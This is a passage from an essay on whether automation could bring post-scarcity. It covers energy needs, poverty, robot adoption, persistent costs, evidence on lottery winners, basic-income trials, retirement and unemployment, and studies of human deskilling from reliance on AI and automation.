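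Lists of this kind also tend to underestimate the energy needed, as Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher is more likely to forget something essential than to count it twice, and may miss the energy that a distant supplier used. Another criticism is that the 2020 study assumes builders replace every home in the world with a highly efficient one, but the researchers calculated that improving old buildings instead would change the energy total by less than 2%.

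Replacing every home would, however, take an enormous amount of work, which the studies don't count. They include the energy needed to heat hospitals and produce food, but not the hours worked by nurses and farmers. Weak post-scarcity requires that people have the necessities *with little human labour*, so a world could have enough energy to provide the necessities for everyone and still not qualify, because most people had to work in the fields.

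Hickel and Sullivan treat energy and material use as a proxy for productive capacity, which is reasonable over decades but not over months, because some capacity can't be converted quickly. A casino builder can switch to flats fairly easily, but a jet engine factory can't start making vaccines within a week.

### Why so many people go without

If the world has the capacity, the shortages must come largely from how that capacity is used and who can pay. *Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (2025), a study of energy and material use by country, finds that the world uses about 2.5 times the energy and materials needed to give everyone a decent life. Current use would still be about 1.5 times the amount needed if the distribution within each country stayed as it is.

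The second number is smaller because, in an unequal country, the average has to rise well above the minimum before the poorest people reach it. Suppose the richer half of a country uses three times as much energy per person as the poorer half. When the poorer half uses 15 gigajoules per person, the richer half uses 45, and the average is 30. With equal shares, the country would need half as much energy to give everyone 15. Millward-Hopkins (2022), in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*, reached a similar conclusion from a model of the whole world.

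National averages can be too optimistic. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues compared each country's average energy use with the minimum needed for a decent life under the best technology, and found that about 100 of 119 countries already exceeded it. A later study, based on what it would take to raise each country's poorest people to a decent standard, found that half of all countries fall short.

Differences between countries are even larger. According to the World Bank, high-income countries have 1,224 watts of renewable generating capacity per person, and low-income countries have 33.6. Even where power lines exist, many households can't afford the connection fee or the wiring.

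Ending extreme poverty would cost little compared with what the world produces. Giving $3 a day to each of the 811 million people below the extreme poverty line would cost about $890 billion a year, or roughly 0.5% of world output. The actual shortfall is smaller because they already have some income. The World Bank estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5% to global emissions. Hickel and Sullivan disagree with the Bank about how to measure poverty and whether growth is the way to end it, but they agree that the physical burden would be modest.

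Money alone might not end extreme poverty. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will live either in Sub-Saharan Africa or in places affected by conflict and weak government, or both. Cash is of limited use to a family if fighting has closed the market. Where markets do work, goods still don't reach everyone, even though no technical obstacle prevents it, so the second step of the popular claim is already failing there.

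### How much work people still do

Even Germany and the United States are still far from Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Both could produce the decent-living basket several times over, so their long hours show how much people want, or feel they need, beyond it.

People in poorer countries work long hours and produce much less than people in rich ones. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, compared with fewer than 2% in the United States. Machines that could do most of this work have existed for decades, but a farmer who has one hectare and earns a few hundred dollars a year can't buy a combine harvester. Bringing the rest of the world to the American level would free far more workers from farming than any new invention could free from American farms.

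Care is harder to mechanise. In 2018 the International Labour Organization (ILO) counted 381 million paid care workers, including teachers, nurses and domestic workers, who made up 11.5% of all workers. It also estimated that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care and housework every day, as much as two billion people working eight-hour days. Construction employs about 7% of the world's workers, and about 4% of workers in the United States install, maintain and repair things. None of these shares has fallen the way farming's has.

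Nearly 300 million people have jobs but still live on less than $3 a day, according to Dawn's *Trade and AI cloud job outlook*, which covers an ILO report from 2026. The World Bank found that adults in poor households are only six percentage points less likely to work than other adults. If more of them had jobs, extreme poverty would fall by about a fifth. It could fall by nearly half if those with jobs earned as much as similar workers who aren't poor.

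Labour is also nearly the only asset that poor households own. Automation may give an engineer in California more free time, but it could close the factory where a garment worker in Bangladesh was earning her way out of poverty. Her government also has much less to redistribute than California's.

There is no official count of the share of work that AI now does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines performed 81% of the tasks in American business in 2023, but that includes every kind of machine, such as engines and ordinary computers. Employment figures are an indirect guide, because employment can stay the same while tasks change. A programmer who hands half of her tasks to AI may keep her job and take on other work. An October 2025 report from Yale University's Budget Lab, cited by Fortune, found that AI had caused no discernible disruption to the broader American labour market since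 the release of ChatGPT. Models have improved greatly since that report.

### What robots can do

AI is progressing much faster on tasks people do at a screen than on those they do with their hands. Factories are the exception, because they can arrange everything around the machine. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), industrial robots in use reached 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

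The world's five million robots amount to about one for every 700 workers. Even in manufacturing, where nearly all of them are, the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 employees. South Korea has 1,066, or roughly one for every nine employees, but its factories still employ millions of people. If the world average kept growing at 9% a year, it would reach South Korea's present level in about 23 years.

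Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, which work outside factories, in 2025. That was a rise of 24%, according to the federation's announcement, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Nearly half were for transport and logistics, such as carrying goods across a warehouse. Many others clean floors or guide visitors. These jobs suit robots because the floor is flat and mistakes usually do little harm, neither of which is true of nursing a patient or mending a roof.

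Robot makers hope that humanoid robots will take over the rest, since a machine shaped like a person could use the same stairs, doors and tools. They sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Many did no productive work, because their buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to train AI. Carmakers, among the earliest users, were testing a few per plant, or a few dozen at most.

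The federation describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and says a person often has to control the robot remotely. Such a robot can keep its operator out of danger, or let someone in Manila stack shelves in Tokyo, but it saves no labour if each robot needs its own operator, whereas one operator supervising ten robots saves nine tenths of the labour. Operator hours per hour of robot work are therefore a better measure of progress than sales or the humanoids' running and boxing at China's robot games.

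Sales may soon be much higher. Reuters quotes a Bank of America estimate that manufacturers will ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, nearly doubling shipments each year. The bank may be counting more kinds of robot than the federation does, which could explain part of the jump from 7,000. Even 1.2 million would be only one for every 3,000 workers.

Robots can be cheap per hour when they repeat one task all day. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations of industrial robots at $16.7 billion. If that refers to the 542,000 that factories installed in 2024, the average is about $31,000 each. A robot that lasts eight years and runs for 4,000 hours a year then costs less than $1 an hour, before electricity, repairs, and the engineering that fits it to its task. A household robot that had the same price and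 lasted as long, but worked for only one hour a day, would cost more than $10 an hour. It would also have to do dozens of different tasks that each take a few minutes.

The economist Ioana Marinescu, who has studied the question with Konrad Kording, expects physical machines to improve more slowly than software. She told Fortune that people have been building machines on a large scale for a couple of centuries, so each further improvement tends to be harder to find. Machines are also specialised, so a better welding robot is no use for picking strawberries. A language model can be useful in many office jobs at once, and the price companies paid for a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) fell from $10 to $2.50 in the year to April 2025. Marinescu agrees with Musk that work is heading towards full automation, but doubts that it will get there within 20 years.

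Her argument from diminishing returns is convincing for motors, gears and batteries. It is weaker for control software, which is as new as the rest of modern AI. The lack of good control software has held robots back for decades. Mechanical arms capable of folding laundry have long existed, but nobody could program them to deal with a crumpled shirt. If AI solves that problem, robots could improve suddenly even though their parts improve slowly. They would still need durable hands and a way to work safely beside children.

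### What has not become cheap

Post-scarcity requires prices to fall, and the American consumer price index shows that this has happened for some goods and services but not others. Between 2000 and 2022, overall prices rose by about 75%. The index for televisions, which is adjusted for improvements in quality, fell by more than 95%. College tuition nearly tripled, and the price of hospital services more than tripled.

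Prices measured in hours of work matter more to someone who hopes to stop working. Hourly pay for ordinary American workers and rents both roughly doubled between 2000 and 2022, so a month's rent still took about as many hours to earn. Tuition took about 40% more hours, and hospital services about 60% more. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because hospitals can now treat diseases that they couldn't treat in 2000, and many students pay less than the advertised price. Even so, rapid progress in electronics did little to reduce the hours that people must work to pay for a home, a degree or an operation.

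Housing has stayed expensive mainly because of land. Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017), in *No Price Like Home*, collected house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. They attribute about 80% of the rise since 1950 to the price of land and the rest to construction costs. Robots that built houses for free would therefore help least in the cities where homes are most expensive, unless governments also let builders put more homes on each plot.

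Care and education stay expensive because they take up other people's time. English nurseries must have at least one adult for every three children under two. If a parent earns the same hourly wage as the nursery worker, an hour of care costs at least a third of an hour's pay, before rent, food and management. Technology can't reduce that minimum while the rule is in force, and most parents of babies probably want the rule.

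AI models can now explain algebra or discuss a rash for almost nothing, which once took an hour with a tutor or a doctor. But much of what families pay for is someone to supervise a class, lift a patient out of bed or stay with a child until six o'clock. These services may remain expensive for families until robots can do the physical work and people trust them with it, or until taxpayers cover the cost.

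| Scale | Present level | What weak post-scarcity would need |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | 811 million people below $3 a day (2026) | Nobody below a much higher minimum |
| Hunger | 645 million people (2025) | Nobody hungry, and a healthy diet within everyone's reach |
| Electricity | 655 million people without it (2024) | Affordable power for everyone |
| Drinking water | 2.1 billion people without a safely managed supply (2024) | A safe supply in every home |
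| Energy | 418 exajoules a year (2019) | 125 to 340 exajoules for 8.5 billion people, depending on the basket and the technology |
| Working time | 1,331 hours a year per worker in Germany, 1,796 in the United States (2024) | Few enough hours that nobody has to work to live well |
| Farming | About a quarter of the world's workers | A few per cent, as in rich countries today |
| Industrial robots | 5 million, nearly all in factories (2025) | Machines that also work on farms, on building sites and in homes |
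| Humanoid robots | About 7,000 sold, many for research (2025) | Reliable work with little or no human control |
| Housing, health care and education | As many hours of pay as in 2000, or more (United States, 2022) | Far fewer hours of pay, or free provision |

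## What people do when they do not have to earn a living

No society has freed everyone from earning a living, but some people already manage without a wage or could if they wanted to. Lottery winners and pensioners have money from other sources. Some people depend on a partner, and citizens of the Gulf states could for a long time count on well-paid government jobs. The unemployed have plenty of time but little money. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) brought together research on all these groups in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* to see how people might fare if AI took over most jobs.

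The review is mainly about whether people are well without work. The claim that everyone would work from passion also depends on how people spend their time, since a pensioner who happily watches television all day isn't producing anything.

### Lottery winners

Most lottery winners keep working. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% did so in several studies of American and Swedish winners. In one of these studies, *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed people in Ohio and Iowa who had won an average of $3.63 million in 1999 dollars. Of the 117 winners in the final sample, 100 had kept working.

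The winners who stopped working had won far more than the others. Those who kept working had won an average of $2.59 million, so the 17 who stopped must have averaged nearly $10 million. The sample may also be unusual, because only 16% of the winners who received the questionnaire replied. Arvey and colleagues cite a 1978 study by H. Roy Kaplan in which nearly 80% of people who won $1 million quit their jobs, but only 11% of winners did in his 1985 survey.

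Swedish lottery winners had less money to live on. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) found that fewer than 12% quit, about 24% took unpaid full-time leave, 16% cut their hours and 62% did none of these. The average prize was just under $400,000 in 2026 dollars. Spread over 40 years at 2% interest, that is less than $15,000 a year, so many winners couldn't have afforded to stop working.

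Earnings are a more sensitive measure than whether people quit. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning, for example because they held the same number of tickets in the same draw. Winners' yearly earnings fell at once by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of about $140,000 therefore cut yearly earnings by roughly $1,500, or 5.5% of the average. In the 2015 version of the study, winners earned an average of 11 cents less over their lifetimes for each dollar of unearned income. Chan and colleagues describe this as winners spending about 11% of their unearned income on leisure.

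Estimates of how much lottery winners cut their earnings are much higher for Americans than for Europeans. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to compare winners' earnings before and after the win, using people who won later as a comparison group. Each extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduced household earnings by about 50 cents on average, ranging from 31 cents for the poorest quarter of winners to 67 cents for the richest. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies found smaller effects because they understated the fall in earnings and overstated the gain in wealth. Even on comparable measures, Europeans cut their earnings by less.

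Earnings can fall by 50 cents for each dollar a household gains even if most lottery winners keep their jobs. If a household gains $20,000 a year and earns $10,000 less, both partners may just be working shorter hours. But it is hard to predict from these studies how much people would work in a post-scarcity economy, because the results differ so much between two rich countries and between large and small prizes.

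### Whether staying in an ordinary job supports the claim

In Arvey and colleagues' survey of lottery winners, 63% carried on full time at the same organisation, and only 3% moved to a full-time job at another. Defenders of the passion claim can point out that these people kept doing useful work when many could have stopped. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million described it as "just a bonus that came my way". Winners were more likely to stay if they were satisfied with their jobs or considered work central to their lives, which suggests that some people already do work they would choose anyway.

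But defenders also argue that the need for money keeps people from the work they would love. If this were common, many winners of large prizes should have changed occupations. Most winners may already have found the right job, or they may have stayed from habit, for the companionship, or because they had no other calling. Gallup found a similar preference when it asked American workers what they would do if they won millions. Among those who expected to keep working, about twice as many wanted to stay in the same job as wanted a new one.

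In a model by Korinek and Juelfs, people with a growing unearned income work at first because they must and later because they choose to. Eventually they stop, unless they value the structure or purpose of a job enough to do it unpaid. Many lottery winners seem to have reached the stage of working by choice, but they still receive a salary. Finding out how many would work from passion would require seeing how many stayed without pay.

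### Trials of guaranteed income

Chan and colleagues left out trials of basic income, partly because most participants still needed to work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 such trials in the United States between 2017 and 2025. The trials paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 each, but only 30 were randomised.

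Two randomised trials, one American and one German, paid people for three years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the American trial, which the research organisation OpenResearch helped to run. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the German trial.

| | United States | Germany |
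|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month |
| Recipients | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low household incomes, in Texas and Illinois | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on low to middling incomes |
| Control group | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | 1,580 people who received no monthly payment |
| Effect on employment | Participation in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points | No measurable change |
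| Effect on working hours | 1 to 2 fewer a week | About 1.3 fewer a week, which could be due to chance |

The American payments raised average household income by about 40%. Recipients cut their hours only slightly, and their partners cut theirs by about as much. For each dollar a household received, it earned about 28 cents less. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment fell by about four percentage points among recipients under 30, with no significant effect among those over 30. OpenResearch treats this age split as exploratory.

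The American researchers also asked participants to record whole days in a phone app. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The results rule out even small changes in the time they spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting or self-improvement. The extra leisure wasn't productive work, but it may have been very welcome, since 57% of participants had children at home and 17% had a second job.

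*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the German recipients spent nearly 8% of their money on charity or on supporting family and friends. Their mental health and satisfaction with life also improved. American recipients felt better in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

These trials refute the prediction that people stop working as soon as they receive free money, but they are a weak test of what people would do with a secure income for life. A 30-year-old whose payments end at 33 still has more than 30 years of earning ahead, and a long gap in employment could make that harder. The American payments came to $12,000 a year, while participants' household income had averaged about $29,900, so few could have replaced their earnings with the payments.

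The small number of recipients matters too. Someone who stops work while all their friends still have jobs may spend weekdays alone and have to explain why they don't work. If a whole town had a secure income, people would have more company during the day and might start more choirs, workshops and volunteer groups. Or they might find it easier to do nothing, because nobody would disapprove. The trials can't show which effect would be larger.

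### Retirement

Retired people are a closer comparison in some ways, because their pensions usually last for life and many of their friends have stopped working too. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to surveys reviewed by Chan and colleagues. In a study that followed people through retirement, about 70% had much the same wellbeing throughout, about 25% felt worse at first and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved, often after leaving jobs that made them stressed or unhappy. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring. Those who died sooner may have fared worse.

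These averages hide a large difference between people who chose to retire and those who didn't. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they had no choice, for example because of illness, redundancy or a relative who needed care. This group reports worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job.

Retirement can also affect memory and thinking. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to retire at different ages, and found that early retirement led to significant drops in cognitive ability. A failing memory may itself cause someone to retire, so comparing retired people with workers of the same age isn't enough to show that retirement caused the decline. Pension rules help to separate cause from effect because they don't depend on any one person's memory. Later studies found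 the same effect within the United States and Britain.

On average, people lose a little of their sense of purpose when they retire, but those who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain purpose. Volunteering also seems to help. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people benefited from volunteering as little as an hour a week, and gained little more beyond two hours. Some of the apparent benefit may be because healthier people are more likely to volunteer. If the benefit is real, people may need far less organised activity than a full-time job provides.

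This is good news for people without jobs, but it gives less support to the claim that everyone would work from passion. If two hours a week are enough to keep someone content, they have little personal reason to do twenty. American surveys suggest only about a quarter of people over 65 volunteer through an organisation in a given year. The Pew Research Center found that Americans aged 60 and over spend more than four hours of their daily leisure time in front of screens. Many retirees also do useful work that is not counted in these figures, such as looking after grandchildren. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but being a child's main carer can be a strain.

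Retirees are also older and more often ill than the people who would stop working in a post-scarcity economy, so a healthy 35-year-old might do much more with free time.

### Unemployment

Economists count people as unemployed if they have no job but want one and are looking for one. Many are young enough to be active, and they have plenty of time, but on average they fare much worse than retirees. Their mental health and life satisfaction decline, and the harm tends to grow the longer they are out of work.

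The clearest evidence comes from workplace closures. A worker who is dismissed individually may already have been ill, but a closure puts healthy and unhealthy workers out of work alike. Browning and Heinesen found that workers in Denmark who lost their jobs in closures had a 79% higher risk of death in the year of the job loss, and the risk was still 11% higher 20 years later. Deaths and hospital stays linked to alcohol, mental illness and traffic accidents all rose, as did suicides. The absolute risk was still small, because few people of working age die in any given year. If 20 out of 10,000 workers would normally have died, a 79% increase would mean about 16 more deaths. Denmark has a strong welfare state, so extreme poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

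Psychologists disagree about why losing a job does so much harm. Marie Jahoda argued that the main cause is losing what she called the latent benefits of work, which a job provides besides pay: a structured day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. David Fryer mainly blamed lost income, because someone who can't pay next month's bills can't plan ahead and so loses control over their life.

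Fryer's account implies that a secure income would remove most of the harm of unemployment, while Jahoda's implies that people would also need something to replace the latent benefits of work. Creed and Macintyre compared the two accounts among unemployed Australians and found some support for both. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of low wellbeing. Status, structured time and collective purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. They surveyed people only once, so low wellbeing may have caused some of these losses rather than the reverse.

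Status seems to matter even when little else changes. A German study found that unemployed people became significantly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement age and officially became pensioners, although their income and daily routine stayed almost the same. Unemployment also does less harm to people whose partners or neighbours are out of work too. Much of the harm may therefore come from being jobless where others expect people to work. That expectation might fade if machines did nearly all the work.

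Chan and colleagues cite research that found employed and unemployed people felt about equally good over the course of a day, even though the unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives. People tend to enjoy leisure more than work, and the unemployed have more time for it.

Time diaries give some idea of what people do with time they no longer spend at paid work. The economists Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis studied how Americans used the working hours they lost in the recession that began in 2007. About 30% of those hours went to work at home, such as cooking and cleaning, and about half went to leisure, mostly sleep and television. Between 2% and 6% went to looking for a job.

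In the early 1930s, Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. People had far more time to read, but borrowing from the village library fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. This shows that free time alone is not enough to make people pursue their interests. But the villagers were poor and worried, so people with a secure income might behave differently.

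### State jobs and financial dependence

The Gulf states shared some of their oil wealth by giving citizens government jobs. In 2001 the public sector employed more than 60% of working citizens in most of these countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. Public-sector employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees, perhaps because their jobs have been more secure, better paid and less demanding. Many young citizens have preferred to wait for a government job rather than take a private one.

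In the Gulf states, foreign workers did most of the building, cleaning and domestic work. Their example therefore shows that people can live well with light duties and generous state support, but not that people would do all the work a society needs out of passion. If no country paid wages, none could hire foreigners to do the rest.

The arrangement also left citizens dependent on the state. After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move people into private jobs, but many citizens expected more pay than private employers offered. Some governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to protests with repression. People would face a similar danger if everyone lived on payments from the owners of machines.

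Research on couples also suggests that choice matters more than whether someone has a job. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work were the worst off, even compared with mothers who worked mainly because they needed the money and would have preferred to stay at home. But even people who choose to depend on a partner take a risk. Women with their own income can leave an unhappy marriage more easily. When American couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many of the women gave up years of earnings to raise children.

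A secure income that does not require the approval of a partner, employer or official could make people less dependent on them. It would help someone leave a bad marriage as well as a bad job. But if the government could withdraw the income from anyone it disliked, recipients would become dependent on the government instead.

### How many people start something new

The strongest support for the passion claim would be people who use their freedom to take up productive work they couldn't afford to do before, as some American lottery winners do. Golosov and colleagues found that an extra $100,000 of wealth made employees about 0.5 percentage points more likely to become self-employed and earn $15,000 a year or less from it, but no more likely to start a business that earned more. People who run such low-profit businesses may well do so because they love the work. But even if the effect grew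 in proportion to the prize, $1 million would lead only about five more employees in every hundred to do this.

Winners who stayed employed didn't change jobs more often, but with an extra $10,000 of unearned income a year, they were about two percentage points more likely to move to an employer that paid lower wages on average and about two points less likely to move to one that paid more. They may have been choosing more satisfying work, though some may just have wanted a shorter commute. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues found no increase in moves to new employers, industries or occupations, and winners' income from self-employment fell.

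Recipients in the cash trials did not take up much new work either. American recipients became more interested in starting a business but were not measurably more likely to start one. Vivalt and colleagues asked them detailed questions about their working conditions and could rule out even small improvements in the quality of their jobs. Overall, recipients were no more likely to be studying, although the estimated effects were larger for younger people.

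In Germany, about 3% more of the recipients were in training or education, a difference that could be due to chance. The German broadcaster DW reported that recipients changed jobs significantly more often than the control group. Bernhard and colleagues found no such increase in social security records, which are probably more reliable on this point because employers supply them.

If the need for money were the main thing keeping most people from work they would love, these studies should have found more change than they did. Someone who wanted to become a cabinetmaker, for example, could have used three years of payments to retrain. A few recipients may have done something like this without affecting the averages, and more might have tried if the payments had been larger or permanent.

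The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Most people who gain some financial freedom don't become idle, and many keep doing useful work, at least while someone pays them for it. Few take up new productive work, and those who stop working or cut their hours seem to spend most of the freed time on leisure. There is even less evidence that any new work people chose would be what a society needs.

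These studies also leave out people who grow up knowing they will never need a wage. Lottery winners and retirees had already spent years in school and at work, which may explain why so many kept their routines. Children raised without the pressure to earn a living might form stronger interests, or they might never develop the habit of sustained effort.

Automation would also remove many of the jobs people now choose to keep. A lottery winner who likes driving a bus can go back to the same depot and colleagues. If buses drove themselves, that person would have to find something new to do, which people in these studies rarely did.

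## Whether people could take over if the machines stopped

If machines did most of a society's work, its safety would depend partly on whether people could take over when the machines failed. No fully automated economy has existed, but researchers have tested doctors, programmers and pilots without their usual automated help. Some organisations and countries have also had to manage without a system they relied on.

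### Doctors, programmers and pilots

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

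The doctors may have become less attentive, but other things changed too. Poland had suspended its cancer screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other differences between the two groups. Even on days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

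A Norwegian trial found no measurable loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then worked without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed measurably better or worse in the last phase than in the first.

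Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for a prompt. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. But the less experienced Norwegians had gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

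AI can also prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which published the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

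The result depended on how people used the assistant. The seven participants who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while the four who let it do all the work averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

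Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes similar experiments with mixed results. In one, with about 1,000 high-school students, those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers did no measurable harm. In another experiment, with 211 participants, people who had used AI did better on a later test without it. The gain was concentrated among those who had asked for explanations, while those who had used AI to write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers 23 studies of programming, found no clear effect on learning.

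Fan concludes that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The experiments that measure what people can do without AI are small, and the companies with data on millions of users don't measure it.

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still steer and read their instruments well, although only two ever practised with all the automatic guidance off. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position or recognising that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on five of 32 occasions, and those five deviations averaged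 4,686 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the mental tasks.

Manual flying skills can also fade without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 airline pilots made a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights and so get less practice, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

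The programmers and the 747 pilots were weakest at noticing that something was wrong and working out why, which are skills people would need if a machine stopped. But nobody in these studies became helpless. The pilots could still fly, and the Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients.

### A firm and a weapons programme that lost a skill

An organisation can lose a skill without anyone noticing. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm whose software kept the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and vehicles, which a business uses for years. Accountants spread an asset's cost over its useful life, so a lorry that costs £60,000 and lasts six years might count as an expense of £10,000 a year. If the business sells the lorry after four years, somebody has to compare the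 sale price with the £20,000 still on the books and record the gain or loss.

Managers dropped the software during a reorganisation. The accountants then found they couldn't do the work without it, which caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happened. As the staff came to rely on the software, they paid less attention to what it did, made less effort to maintain their skills, and checked its results less carefully. These changes can reinforce each other. An accountant who has forgotten how to calculate a figure is less likely to notice when it is wrong, and without finding mistakes has little reason to relearn the calculation. As long as the software works, the loss of skill does not show in the accounts.

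The disruption showed the firm what it had lost, and the 2018 study describes how the staff and the firm recovered. It helped that the skill was missing only inside the firm. Fixed-asset accounting is part of ordinary accountancy training, and people in thousands of other firms do it every day. Late accounts are also expensive but not deadly. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen argues that firms need to let obsolete skills go, and that the danger arises when workers remain responsible for a task they no longer understand.

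Outside help is harder to find when nobody else has the skill. Until 1989, a plant in Tennessee made Fogbank, a secret material that the United States uses in some nuclear warheads. The government needed more when it decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

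Engineers built a new plant and repeated the old process as well as they could, but the product was sometimes not good enough. According to an account from Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, modern purification removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The people who ran the original process never knew that it depended on this impurity. The agency made usable Fogbank again in 2008, after spending about $69 million on the production problems.

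People forgot how to make Fogbank because they had stopped making it, not because its production had been automated. But the case shows how long recovery can take even with plenty of money, skilled chemists and old samples. The delay did little harm because work on the existing warheads could wait. Eight years would be far too long to relearn how to make a fertiliser or a vaccine that millions of people needed.

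### Food and electricity

The worst case for a whole society is a long loss of electricity and industry. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would change if a solar storm, a cyberattack or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere wrecked power grids worldwide. In the model, yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, when farmers could still ration their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, and by 35% to 48% once those stocks ran out. Some regions in Europe and the Americas lost up to 75%, while most African countries lost much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

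People directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013. Most of the rest feeds animals, and some becomes fuel. If people ate the maize and soybeans instead, a harvest reduced to 52% to 65% of today's would contain roughly as many calories as they now get directly from crops.

But a city can't use food in a field without lorries, mills and fuel, and the yield estimates don't cover transport. They may also assume too much skill, because the model relies on differences between places that use more and less machinery and fertiliser today. Farmers who manage without these inputs now have done so all their lives, whereas a farmer in Iowa would have to learn, and a farm run by robots for thirty years might not have a farmer at all.

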